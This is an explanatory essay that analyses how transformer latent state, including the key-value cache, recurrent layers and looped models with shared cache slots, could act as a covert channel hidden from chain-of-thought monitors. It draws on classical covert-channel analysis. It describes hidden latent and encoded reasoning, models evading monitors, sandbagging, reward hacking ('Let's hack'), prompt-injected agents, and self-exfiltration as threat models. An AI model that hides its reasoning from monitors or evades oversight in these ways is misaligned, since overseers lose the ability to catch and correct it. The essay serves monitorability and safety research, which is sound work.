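# Hidden State Carried Between Tokens as a Covert Channel in Language Models

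## How a language model carries state from one token to the next

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. To choose each token, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers called activations, some of which affect what it computes at later tokens. The activations that a model computes and may reuse make up its latent state. A model can therefore pass information forward both through its text, which anyone can read, and through its latent state, which is not visible in the output and takes special tools to read.

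Many current models reason in text before they answer, and developers check that text for mistakes or bad intent. This check misses anything a model works out only in its latent state. In computer security, a covert channel is a path along which information flows in violation of a stated policy. Engineers of trusted computer systems developed a procedure for identifying such a path, measuring how much information it can carry, and then removing it, limiting it or auditing its use. Applying that procedure to a language model first requires knowing how state moves from one token to the next, which depends mostly on the model's architecture.

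### One token through a transformer

The transformer is the standard architecture for large language models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Given the prompt "Fido is a", where we assume each word is one token, a good model should continue with "dog".

The model first looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a vector (list of numbers) that is the same wherever the token occurs. In Gemma 3-4B, a small open model from Google, the vector has 2,560 entries. It then passes through a stack of layers, 34 of them in Gemma. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so the vector is always the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each token in the text has its own.

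A layer has two parts. One is a small neural network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on a single token's vector in isolation. The other is attention, and it is the only place in the stack where the computation at one token draws on the computation at another. From the running vector x at each token, the layer makes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying x with three matrices that training has fixed:

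q = xQ,  k = xK,  v = xV

The query works like a search term, the key like a label, and the value holds the content behind the label. The layer compares the query at token i with the key of every token j up to and including i, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

a(i, j) = exp(q(i)·k(j)/√d) / Σₘ exp(q(i)·k(m)/√d),  with m running from 1 to i

Here d is the length of the key vector. The layer then computes the weighted sum of the values, Σ a(i, j) v(j), and adds it to the running vector at token i. In the example, a large weight on "Fido" carries the information that the text is about a pet to the position of "a", where the model predicts the next word. Real layers run several such attention heads in parallel, each with its own matrices, and rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that the attention weights depend on word order. *The Residual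 Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations in full.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. It then either draws one token at random according to those probabilities (sampling) or takes the most probable one (greedy decoding). If the chosen token is "dog", the program appends "dog" to the text, looks up its embedding, and starts again at layer 1.

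No token attends to later tokens, so the keys and values of "Fido" stay the same as the text grows. The program can therefore store them in the key-value cache, or simply the cache, and reuse them. The cache fills in two phases, which Liu (2026) describes in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of ways for models to exchange internal state. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores its keys and values. During decoding, it generates one token at a time and adds one new set of keys and values at each step. Each token in Gemma 3-4B adds 136 kilobytes to the cache, according to Qasim and colleagues, though the token's identity fits in a few bytes.

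### Which stored states a layer can read

A layer cannot read everything in the cache. Write h₀(i) for the embedding of token i and hₗ(i) for its running vector after layer l. Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, condense the whole architecture into one line, given here with tokens numbered from 1:

hₗ(i) = Layerₗ( hₗ₋₁(i); hₗ₋₁(1), …, hₗ₋₁(i−1) )

Layer l at token i receives only the outputs of layer l−1 at that token and earlier ones. The table shows what this allows in a three-layer model that has processed "Fido" and "is" and is now processing "a".

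| Layer at work on "a" | Makes direct use of | Can feel the effect of | Has no access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | h₀ of "Fido" and "is" | h₀ | h₁, h₂, h₃ |
| Layer 2 | h₁ of "Fido" and "is" | h₀, h₁ | h₂, h₃ |
| Layer 3 | h₂ of "Fido" and "is" | h₀, h₁, h₂ | h₃ |

Layers 1 and 2 compute h₂ of "Fido". During generation, it is already in memory, as layer 3's keys and values, before the model starts on "a". Layers 1 and 2 cannot read it when they process "a". Layer 3 can, but after layer 3 the model only has to choose the next token. No layer reads the top state, h₃ of "Fido", so the program never caches it and uses it only to predict the token after "Fido".

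Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, call such state "depth-frozen". It persists, but only layers above the one that made it can read it. In their notation, layer ℓ at token t can read states (t′, ℓ′) from earlier tokens (t′ < t) and lower layers (ℓ′ < ℓ).

Information moving through latent state therefore climbs one layer with every step. One of the longest routes in the example runs from the embedding of "Fido" to layer 1 at "Fido", then to layer 2 at "is", then to layer 3 at "a", which is three steps if a whole layer counts as one. A prompt of a thousand tokens would offer an enormous number of other routes, but none would have more than three steps. More tokens let a transformer do more computation in parallel, but they do not lengthen the chain of results that each depend on the one before, unless something carries a result from the top layer back to the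 bottom. Researchers call the length of the longest chain without a readable step the opaque serial depth.

The restriction lets a model process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. The blogger nostalgebraist asks in *information flow in transformers* why the early layers of a model that is writing should have to work from half-processed material when the fully processed results for earlier tokens are already in memory. In training, the whole text exists from the start, so the model can compute layer 1 for all its tokens at once, then layer 2 for all of them, and so on up. If layer 1 at "is" needed the output of layer 3 at "Fido", it would have to wait for "Fido" to finish, and the model would have to process every training text token by token, as older recurrent networks did. With the restriction, the model performs the same computation whether it processes tokens in parallel or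 one at a time, so it can train in parallel and still write sequentially.

Wang and colleagues point out that the restriction has no benefit during generation, because the model produces tokens one at a time anyway. Both their group and Tang and Lu have built models that break it by feeding higher-layer state into lower layers at the next token.

### The cache as saved recomputation

A standard transformer's cache contains only what can be recomputed from the text. Each embedding depends only on its token, and the model computes every later vector from the embeddings through operations fixed by training. Chance enters only when the model samples a token, and the sampled token appears in the text. So if someone deletes the cache and runs the same tokens through the same model, they get the same keys and values, and the same probabilities for the next token. The cache only saves the program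 from running the whole text again for every new token.

Qasim and colleagues compared generation with and without the key-value cache in six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters. Each model generated 30 tokens each way under greedy decoding, and the two outputs matched at every token. They also rebuilt the keys and values from the residual stream without error, except that in layers that attend only to a sliding window of recent tokens, rebuilding the keys also required the token's position within the window. They concluded that the cache carries no information beyond the residual stream. This conclusion is limited because the residual stream is itself latent state. For oversight, it is more useful to know that the tokens determine both the cache and the residual stream.

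Running a model with a cache is mathematically equivalent to running it without one, but on a computer the results can differ slightly because of rounding. Models often use 16-bit numbers, which have so few digits that (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the two kinds of run add the same quantities in different orders. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared them on grade-school mathematics problems, using three open models and generating up to 128 tokens per problem. In every case the two texts eventually differed, even under greedy decoding. With 32-bit numbers, no tokens differed.

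The study that found a perfect match and the one that found universal divergence can both be right. The proof by Qasim and colleagues covers only computations that keep the order of operations the same, and their runs were short. A tiny numerical difference changes the text only where two candidate tokens are almost tied, and longer runs contain more near-ties. Rounding explains one finding less well. The cached runs scored higher in eight of nine conditions, and there is no obvious reason for rounding errors to favour right answers. Chodavarapu and Xu interpret the gap as a sign that the two runs differ systematically, not as a measure of reasoning ability. Rounding makes it harder to replay a run exactly, but it does not turn the cache into an independent memory, since the same input on the same hardware gives the same discrepancy each time.

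Latent state still flows between tokens if the cache is deleted. A program that discarded its cache after every token would need more computation, because it would have to recompute layer 2's key and value for "Fido" before it could run layer 2 at "a". Layer 2 at "a" would still read them, and nobody reading the text would see that state pass between the two positions. The analysis should therefore focus on the flow of latent state from token to token. The cache makes that flow easier to examine because it is an object in memory that an engineer can measure, copy, alter or erase.

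### Why overseers read the chain of thought

A chain of thought is the text a model writes as it works towards an answer. It started as a prompting technique, when researchers noticed that models solve more problems if asked to think out loud. Developers now train reasoning models to do this at length before they answer or act. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that this text is worth reading because the training typically rewards the final answer and doesn't grade the reasoning directly. The reasoning can therefore contain things that training would have penalised in the answer, including an intention to cheat. Models that exploited flaws in a task have written "Let's hack" in their chains of thought. An agent that fell for malicious instructions on a web page wrote "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me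 to".

A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system, usually another language model, that reads a model's chain of thought and flags what looks suspicious. The developer can then block the action, substitute a safer one or investigate further. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its chain of thought or both. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the practice as an important part of OpenAI's safety strategy. How well such monitoring works depends on a model's monitorability, which the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree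 to which overseers can tell from the available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

Korbak and colleagues also give an architectural reason to expect the text to be informative. In the three-layer example, only the sampled token passes from the top of the stack back to the bottom. They argue that in a standard transformer, the chain of thought is therefore the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. They add that the gravest harms, such as a sophisticated cyberattack or a model copying itself out of its developer's control, probably take long planning, which needs a working memory to hold intermediate results for later steps. The stack provides only a fixed number of steps, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through the text at some point. Because models learn language from human writing, they also tend by default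 to use words as people do, so people can follow what they write. Korbak and colleagues call this combination the externalized reasoning property.

The architectural half of the argument is solid for standard transformers because it follows directly from the equation for a layer. However, "only route" applies only to information moving from higher layers to lower ones. Information can still move up the layers at every token without appearing in the text, so the layer-1 state of "Fido" can reach layer 2 at any later token. The route down is also limited to what one vocabulary entry can convey, which is at most about 15 to 17 bits per token by Liu's estimate. A token that carries a result back to the bottom of the stack therefore need not carry the reasoning behind it.

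Present models tend to write reasoning that people can understand, but the architecture doesn't guarantee this. Korbak and colleagues accept that a model could come to use tokens with meanings of its own. They also accept that, even on a hard task, the visible reasoning might look harmless while the incriminating part stayed in the activations. They distinguish tasks that require a model to reason in text from tasks where it only tends to. On the second kind, the model could leave its reasoning out of the text, and some dangerous actions may require little reasoning at all.

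The chain of thought may be an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, because some of the computation may happen in the latent state, which a reader of the text cannot see.

Models appear to be getting better at reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that this ability is stronger in models whose base version, the model before any further training, predicts text better. Some changes to the architecture also strengthen it. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through the chain of thought as they grow more capable. AISI, the British institute that tests frontier models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (Taylor et al., 2026) that several of the properties that make the models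 monitorable are weakening, some faster than it had anticipated.

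## Stating what must be visible, and whether the cache is a covert channel

Some of a model's computation does not appear in its text, and whether that matters depends on what the text is supposed to show. Security engineers had the same problem defining a leak inside a computer, and they eventually defined a covert channel relative to a stated policy. Applying their procedure to a language model therefore starts with writing a policy for what the text must show.

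### From the confinement problem to covert channel analysis

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on confidential data and be sure the program did not leak it. A leak generally leaves no sign, unlike a mistake in the program's work, which produces wrong outputs. Lampson listed several ways a program could leak data. It could write the data to a file in its owner's directory, or encode a few bits in the bill for its services, which the owner has to see. It could also vary its computation and disk use, so that another program on the same machine could read the signal from changes in the machine's performance.

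Lampson called only the effect on performance a covert channel, meaning one not intended for information transfer. He classed the file as storage and the bill as a legitimate channel. Millen points out in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that engineers now count storage channels as covert too. Cutting a program off from all others would confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical. He proposed instead that the customer should determine everything the program feeds into the bill and the system load. Enforcing this could take a lot of resources, so a customer who could accept some leakage might settle for a limit on the channel's capacity.

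The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, first published in 1983, graded the security of computer systems and required vendors to carry out a covert channel analysis for the higher grades, B2 to A1. The National Computer Security Center's *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993) describes the method.

The guide lists four older definitions of a covert channel, criticises them for not depending explicitly on a policy, and adopts one that does. The definition uses a policy model M, which states which subjects (users or processes) may communicate, and an operating system that implements it. A potential communication between two subjects in the system is covert if and only if M forbids any communication between the corresponding subjects. Suppose a strict policy forbids all communication between two processes, while a looser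 one lets the less secret process send data to the more secret one. A path that carries data in that direction is covert under the strict policy and authorised under the looser one, on the same machine.

The guide divides covert channels into storage and timing channels. In a storage channel, one process writes to a storage location, directly or indirectly, and another reads it. For instance, UNIX returns an error when a process tries to delete a directory that has files in it. A process with access to secrets can send one bit at a time by adding or removing a file, and a process without that access can read each bit by trying to delete the directory and checking for the error.

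In a timing channel, one process varies its use of a resource such as the processor, and another detects the effect on its own response time. Van Vleck (1990), in *Timing Channels*, recalls telling his colleague Bob Mullen in about 1976 that such channels were too slow and noisy to matter on the Multics operating system. A few days later, Mullen showed him two processes exchanging typed phrases at teletype speed. One caused page faults, which are requests for data not currently in main memory, and the other observed how long they took. The guide keeps the distinction between storage and timing channels for consistency with the criteria, though it finds no fundamental theoretical difference between them.

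An analyst identifies the covert channels, determines the maximum rate of each, handles them according to a defined policy, and produces evidence that the handling covers every channel.

To identify covert channels, analysts first use tools that examine specifications or code and list potential channels. They then look for a scenario in which a sender could alter the resource and a receiver could detect the change. Sometimes no such scenario exists. For example, the UNIX calls for reading and writing a file share an internal function, and some flows through that function occur only in write mode. A read call can never trigger those flows, so for that call they remain only potential channels.

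### Attention as a flow between two parties

The parts of a covert channel have counterparts in a transformer, here in the three-layer model running on "Fido is a":

| Role | UNIX directory | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Process with access to secrets | Computation at "Fido" |
| Receiver | Process without access | Computation at "a" |
| Shared resource | Whether the directory is empty | Keys and values stored for "Fido" |
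| Observer | Administrator reading an audit record | Monitor that sees only the text |

*Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (Kemmerer, 1983) gives four minimum criteria for a storage channel. The sender and receiver must have access to the same attribute of a shared resource. The sender must be able to change it, and the receiver must be able to detect the change. Something must also start the exchange and keep its events in order. Attention meets all four criteria. The computation at "Fido" determines the stored keys and values, and the computation at "a" reads them. The order of the tokens supplies the sequence, so a transformer doesn't need the extra signals that processes on a shared computer often need to stay synchronised.

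Mechanically, the cache works as a storage channel. A standard transformer has no timing channels inside its layer stack, because a timing channel needs a clock and the layers have none.

Whether the channel is covert depends on the policy. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, introduced a precise way to write one, called noninterference. They separated the policy from the system, so that one could ask of any system whether it satisfies a given policy. Let w be a sequence of commands from all the users of a machine, and let w/X be the same sequence with user X's commands deleted. Then X does not interfere with user Y if, for every sequence w,

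output to Y after w = output to Y after w/X

The condition is that nothing user X does can affect what user Y sees. The users can be processes, and the condition does not refer to mechanism or motive.

Plain noninterference is too strict for a language model, because earlier tokens are supposed to influence later ones. The overseer is concerned with the route that influence takes. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, analysed policies that restrict the route, with the example of a device that encrypts network traffic. Messages arrive in plain form on its "red" side and leave from its "black" side. Their bodies must pass through an encryption unit, while their headers, which the network has to read, go through a bypass. Red necessarily affects black, but it may do so only through those two components. The permissions are intransitive, because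 red may influence the encryption unit and the encryption unit may influence black, but red may not influence black directly.

The corresponding policy for a language model would be

latent state at earlier tokens → text → latent state at later tokens

with no direct arrow from the earlier state to the later one. Rushby notes that it is a separate problem to specify what the permitted components must do. An encryption unit could encrypt badly, and a chain of thought could be false even if every piece of information had to pass through it.

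### Three policies for the text

An overseer could ask for different amounts of visibility. Three candidate policies, from the strictest to the loosest, are:

- Full disclosure: all information used must be in the text.
- Visible steps: all decisive reasoning steps must be in the text.
- Detectable harm: enough must be in the text to detect harmful intent.

Ordinary attention violates full disclosure. The state at "Fido" may already encode that this is probably a dog's name, which the text doesn't state, and the computation at "a" uses it to predict "dog". Rushby's kind of policy leaves out this direct arrow from hidden state to later computation. Every layer above the first reads such intermediate results, whether the model is planning a cyberattack or closing a bracket, so enforcing the policy would require removing attention from every layer but the first. Because every transformer breaks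 the rule at almost every token, an overseer can't use violations to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Counting information as "in the text" whenever someone could recover it from the text would change the full-disclosure policy from flagging everything to flagging nothing. The tokens determine the cache, so anyone with the model's weights can recompute all of it. Every standard transformer would therefore comply, even one whose activations encoded a plan to steal money. A model with latent feedback, which returns late-layer state to early layers, would also comply as long as the choice of tokens was the only source of randomness.

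To test for noninterference, an experimenter has to alter the stored state while leaving the text alone. Comparing two ordinary runs with the same text cannot reveal a direct flow, because their latent states are the same apart from rounding.

The visible-steps policy lets attention carry intermediate results but limits how much hidden reasoning can build on them. It needs a rule for what counts as a readable step and a way to measure the computation between such steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) provide that measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They count opaque serial depth between points they mark as interpretable, such as the tokens a transformer produces.

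Expressed as a channel-control policy, the requirement is that state computed at one layer may reach the same or a lower layer at a later token only through the text. A standard transformer's architecture guarantees this because its direct connections between tokens lead only to higher layers. Under this policy, its cache is therefore not a covert channel, but a direct connection from the top layer back to the bottom one would be.

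This architectural rule covers only part of the visible-steps policy. It forces long chains of dependent steps into the text, but a decisive step can be short. A model might decide to cheat within a few layers and then write a long, accurate account of how to do the rest of the task. The network's depth cannot show that no decisive step is missing, so a developer would have to say which steps are decisive and then test whether the text contains them.

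The result also depends on which text one accepts as readable. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) proposes a test based on where the text comes from. The model must have learned to produce the text by imitating material people can understand, which includes code and images. Its possible outputs must stay within the vocabulary of that material, apart from a few special symbols with defined meanings. Finally, developers must not modify the model to treat the output as some other kind of data. This last condition excludes feeding back the sum of several tokens' embeddings, as well as text that training has optimised to encode activations.

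A developer can apply this test before training a model, so it is useful for deciding what to build. But ordinary reinforcement learning never disqualifies the text, even if it makes the chain of thought illegible. A model could therefore have a low score for hidden depth and still write gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation and want developers to report the measure alongside direct tests of monitorability.

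The choice of what counts as readable can change a model's estimated opaque serial depth by more than a factor of ten. DiffusionGemma is a text diffusion model, which revises its output over several passes instead of writing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 23,571 on the model's opaque serial depth if its intermediate text counts as readable, about 1.1 times the 21,235 of the Gemma 4 model used for comparison. These figures count small operations, not whole layers. If the intermediate text doesn't count as readable, the depth grows roughly in proportion to the number of passes. The model can make up to 48 passes, although it usually stops after 12 to 16.

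The detectable-harm policy requires the least to be visible in the text. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, describes how a developer might defend a version of it with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would argue that the model cannot carry out the dangerous act without using its chain of thought, and that a monitor will catch the relevant reasoning if the model does use it. For example, if the danger is that a model copies itself off its developer's servers, the developer would first test whether it can do so without reasoning in text, and then whether the monitor flags reasoning about an escape.

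This argument does not require the chain of thought to be a faithful record. It may contain irrelevant reasoning, and the model may reason in latent state on harmless tasks. Schulz even accepts useful computation on filler tokens, which carry no information about the task but give the model more positions to compute at, as long as the capability tests accounted for it. Under this policy, the flow through the cache is a violation only if it enables a dangerous act without leaving enough evidence in the text.

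That makes the policy usable, but it also makes the policy depend heavily on the tests. A model may do its reasoning in what looks like the final answer, so a test meant to exclude the chain of thought can overstate what the model does without one. The model may also underperform on purpose. The monitor must withstand attempts at evasion too. Schulz cites experiments by Emmons and colleagues in which models evaded a monitor completely after enough reinforcement learning against it.

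This defence also doesn't fully match the policy's wording, because an intention can be simple enough to fit in latent state and might not be revealed. Schulz's argument supports only the claim that the planning required for a difficult harmful act would be visible. A developer would need some other safeguard against harmful acts that need little planning. The policy still seems the most workable of the three, because it requires visibility only for a specific danger and leaves ordinary computation alone.

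### The objection from a single program

The classical cases involve two parties with different permissions sharing a machine, but in a language model the sender and receiver are the same program at two moments. Kemmerer held that a channel matters only if the sender and receiver are in distinct protection domains and are not allowed to communicate directly. He wrote that no channel exists if a process can sense only changes it made itself. His shared resource matrix, a table for finding channels, has a separate label for cases where the sender and receiver are the same. An analyst who followed this rule could dismiss every flow through attention.

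The cache seems unlike a covert channel in other ways too. Lampson defines a covert channel as one not intended for information transfer, but attention's designers built it to carry information between tokens. Kemmerer's definition doesn't fit either, because it covers things that people don't normally regard as containers for data, such as file locks, and the cache is a container for data. Kemmerer adds that using a covert channel requires collusion between someone authorised to have the information and someone who isn't. A model that works out "dog" without writing it down has no second party to collude with and isn't necessarily concealing anything.

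Classical analysis looks for flows that could occur, whether or not anyone intends to use them for concealed communication. The guide's definition covers any potential communication, and noninterference compares outputs regardless of intent. To classify a potential channel as real, an analyst needs a workable scenario for using it, without having to identify anyone who has used it. Engineers did this work for years without a public answer on whether anyone had exploited a covert channel. Millen recalls that Bob Morris finally confirmed at a workshop that someone had.

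Under the same definition, a path's intended function does not matter if a policy forbids the flow. The definition needs some adjustment for language models, because it applies to subjects that are forbidden to communicate at all, whereas a model's earlier computation is allowed to communicate with its later computation through the text. Rushby's channel-control policies cover this case.

A harder objection is that the sender and receiver are the same program. Kemmerer's rule made sense for policies that separated processes only from one another. But a policy can also divide a single device, as in Rushby's encryption controller, and an overseer could likewise put the computation at earlier and later tokens in different domains.

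Lampson provides a closer precedent. The first leak on his list is a program with memory, which can collect data and hold it until its owner calls. He concluded that a confined program must be memoryless, meaning that it cannot preserve information within itself from one call to the next. A transformer runs once for each token it generates, and the cache preserves state between those runs. But Lampson worried about memory because an outsider would eventually collect the data, whereas the cache passes information to the model's own later computation. The risk here is that an overseer loses the chance to see a plan before the model acts on it.

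The reply therefore succeeds in defending the method. Once someone states a policy that separates earlier computation from later computation, an analyst can look for paths that violate it and measure them. But those paths may not be dangerous. Classical analysts had the same problem on a smaller scale. According to the guide, an automated analysis of SCOMP, a secure Honeywell system, found 68 flows that it could not prove legal, but only 14 of them produced covert channels. Another tool flagged 117 illegal flows in a program of about twenty lines, and all but one were false alarms. A search for every flow through attention would produce a far longer list, mostly of computation that no overseer has reason to forbid.

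The classical worst-case assumption also needs more justification for language models. Engineers assumed that a malicious program, a Trojan horse, might exploit a channel as fast as the channel allowed. A language model learns to use its latent state through training, which may never produce anything like a Trojan horse. A worst-case limit is still useful because it holds whatever the model has learned, but the existence of a path is not evidence that a model uses it to deceive anyone.

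### Coded text and leaked caches

A model could also hide its reasoning from a reader by encoding it in the text it writes. Millen calls the general technique information hiding. The parties are allowed to communicate, but someone censors the content, so they hide a message inside something permitted. The standard example alters the last two bits of each pixel in a picture, which no viewer would notice. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes encoded reasoning from invisible reasoning, in which the hidden computation takes place in latent representations. It cites Roger and Greenblatt, who trained language models to encode reasoning steps in text without readers noticing. Schulz also treats encoded reasoning and latent reasoning as different threats.

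A coded message can carry far less information than the cache stores, since it is limited by the choice of tokens. But it can take a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom, which ordinary attention cannot do. A model could therefore use a code to extend its hidden reasoning over any number of tokens while leaving its opaque serial depth unchanged, because the measure would count each token as readable. Rewording the text can destroy a code, but it doesn't stop the model from carrying latent state, which the model computes anew as soon as it reads the reworded version.

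The cache also creates a privacy problem. Companies that run language models store users' caches and may share them between machines, and someone who obtains a cache could learn what a user typed. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025), a study of this risk, explains that fast systems deliberately keep the cache outside the trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware, because the cache is so large. This problem has little to do with oversight, because an overseer already has the text and wants to know what the model computed from it. Encrypting the stored cache could protect the user, but it would not change the flow of state between tokens.

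## Listing every carrier of hidden state

The visible-steps policy allows latent state to reach the same or a lower layer at a later token only through the text. To check whether a model complies, an analyst needs a list of every carrier, meaning any store or connection through which state computed at one token can affect a later one. Any carrier missing from the list will also be missing from later measurements. Kemmerer designed the shared resource matrix to make such lists systematic.

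### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Each row of the matrix is an attribute of a resource that several processes share, and each column is an operation they can call. The analyst reads the description of each operation and enters R where the operation references the attribute and M where it modifies it. The university lecture *Detecting Covert Channels* gives the example of file size, which has R under reading and M under writing, creating and destroying. Attributes need separate rows because one process might learn only a file's size and another only whether it is locked.

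Kemmerer works through a toy system in which a process must open a file before reading it and lock it before writing to it. Each file has an in-use set, which lists the processes that have it open. This is part of the matrix:

| Attribute of a file | Open | Close | Lock | Unlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-use set | R, M | R, M | R | |
| Locked or not | R | | R, M | R, M |

Only a row with both an M and an R can meet Kemmerer's conditions for a storage channel. The analyst must also think of a scenario that starts the exchange and keeps it in order. The in-use set allows such a scenario because a lock fails while any process has the file open. A process that may only read the file can send a 1 by opening it or a 0 by leaving it closed. A process that may only write to the file then tries to lock it and learns the bit from whether the lock fails.

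Some information flows in two steps. Suppose a login operation reads the password file and then updates a record of active users, and a second operation reads that record. The second operation never reads the password file, but what it reads may depend on a password. Kemmerer therefore adds an R for the password file under the second operation, and repeats this for the whole matrix until there is nothing left to add, which gives the matrix's transitive closure. The analyst then examines each remaining R and decides whether a legal channel already connects the two processes, the flow carries no useful information, the sender and receiver are the same, or the flow is a potential covert channel.

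Kemmerer says the matrix increases confidence that an analyst has found every channel but doesn't guarantee it. The matrix also depends on how good the descriptions used to build it are. The National Computer Security Center's guide compares a matrix built from the reference manuals of Xenix, a version of UNIX, with an automated analysis of the source code. For one of three internal variables, the manuals missed about half of the relevant operations. Research papers on language models are also descriptions of this kind, and in at least one case below, the wording doesn't make clear whether a path exists.

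### Columns for a language model

For a language model, each row is a carrier. In place of M and R, two columns list the layers that write to the carrier and the layers that read it at a later token. A layer counts as writing to a carrier if its output goes into it, so layer 1 at "Fido" writes the keys and values that layer 2 reads at "is".

The table needs two more columns because an overseer has the text. The first records whether the same state comes back after a text-only restart, in which someone deletes all latent state and gives the model the text as an ordinary prompt. The second records whether the text determines the state, given the model's weights and an exact replay of the run. The two entries can differ because a model may process a prompt in parallel but generate tokens one at a time, and in some designs these procedures produce different states.

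### The standard cache and layers that share it

In a standard transformer, each layer reads state from the layer below it. The text determines all of this state, so a restart restores it apart from rounding. Sharing parts of the cache between layers, which developers want to do because the cache uses so much memory, doesn't necessarily change this. Filippova, Grangier and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Stochastic KV Routing* that caching *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* for Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, would take about 1.4 times as much memory as the model's weights.

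Their remedy, developed at Apple, lets some layers use another layer's keys and values. During training, each layer randomly attends either to its own keys and values or to those of an earlier layer, so it learns to work with both. After training, the developer picks which layers keep a cache, and each remaining layer uses the nearest cache below it. State therefore still moves only from lower layers to higher ones. If layers 1 and 3 of a five-layer model keep their caches, layer 2 uses layer 1's, layers 4 and 5 use layer 3's, and the total cache shrinks by 60%.

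### Recurrent state

Some architectures replace the growing cache with a state of fixed size. In the simplest form of linear attention, each layer keeps a matrix S and updates it at every token using that token's key k and value v:

S(t) = S(t−1) + v(t) k(t)ᵀ

The layer then reads the matrix by multiplying it by the token's query, S(t) q(t). State-space layers work similarly but also shrink or rotate the old state before adding to it. Earlier tokens no longer have their own entries, so the layer cannot look them up individually.

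The visible-steps rule, read literally, forbids this carrier, because layer 2's state at "Fido" goes straight into layer 2's state at "is". But the update is linear, so a computer can group the additions in any way and process a whole text in parallel. A long series of updates therefore doesn't amount to a long chain of reasoning. Wang and colleagues note that linearity also limits what such layers can represent, and that designers usually combine them with ordinary attention layers. In a recurrent network with nonlinear updates, each update could process the result of the one before, so a long series could amount to a long chain of reasoning. A restart restores the state of a linear layer, again apart from rounding.

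### Loops, and slots that loops share

A looped transformer applies the same block of layers several times for each token, which gives it more computation without more parameters. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained one called Huginn, with 3.5 billion parameters, on 800 billion tokens. It has two layers that prepare the input, a block of four that loops, and two that produce the output:

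e = P(x)
s₀ = random noise
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r
p = C(sᵣ)

P, R and C are the three groups of layers, x is the text, and p contains the probabilities for the next token. The loop receives the prepared input e on every pass, which keeps the process stable. With 32 loops, a token passes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. More loops improved the model's scores on reasoning benchmarks, sometimes dramatically, and the model needed no training examples of written reasoning.

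*LoopCoder-v2* (2026) explains that standard implementations store separate keys and values for every loop. Loop 3 at "is" therefore reads what loop 3 stored at "Fido". Such a model is equivalent to a very deep standard transformer whose layers share weights, and state moves only upward. The random starting state is a small complication because the text alone doesn't determine it, but when Geiping and colleagues started the model from different random states, it followed similar trajectories.

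Storing every loop separately multiplies the size of the cache by the number of loops. To save memory, Geiping and colleagues gave each token a fixed number of slots, k, and had loop i read and write slot i mod k, the remainder when i is divided by k. With ten loops and five slots, each slot serves two loops:

| Slot | Loops that write it at "Fido" | What it holds when "Fido" is finished | First loop to read it at "is" |
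|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 6 | State from loop 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 and 7 | State from loop 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 and 8 | State from loop 8 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 and 9 | State from loop 9 | 4 |
| 0 | 5 and 10 | State from loop 10 | 5 |

At "Fido", loop 1 fills slot 1 and loop 6 later overwrites it. When the model moves on to "is", loop 1 opens slot 1 and finds state that has already been through five loops and part of a sixth. Loops 2 to 5 at "is" process it further, and loop 6 puts the result back in slot 1 of "is". Then loop 1 at "a" reads it. The path is

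"Fido" loop 6 → "is" loop 1 → … → "is" loop 6 → "a" loop 1

and it gains five loops at every token. None of it passes through the text, so the limit of ten loops per token does not limit the length of the chain. With ten slots, loop 1 at "is" would have found only the state from loop 1 at "Fido", and there would be no way down.

Both kinds of sharing were meant to save memory, not to lengthen hidden reasoning. But Filippova and colleagues' layers borrow only from lower layers, whereas the early loops in Huginn borrow from later ones. Sharing slots in Huginn required no retraining and caused no visible loss in performance. With four slots, the model scored 5.86 on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, compared with 5.63 in its standard configuration.

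The downward path exists only while the model is generating. When the model processes a prompt in parallel, all the tokens go through loop 1 together, so loop 1 at "is" reads slot 1 of "Fido" while that slot still holds state from loop 1. Restarting from the text alone would therefore produce a different state from the one the model had while writing.

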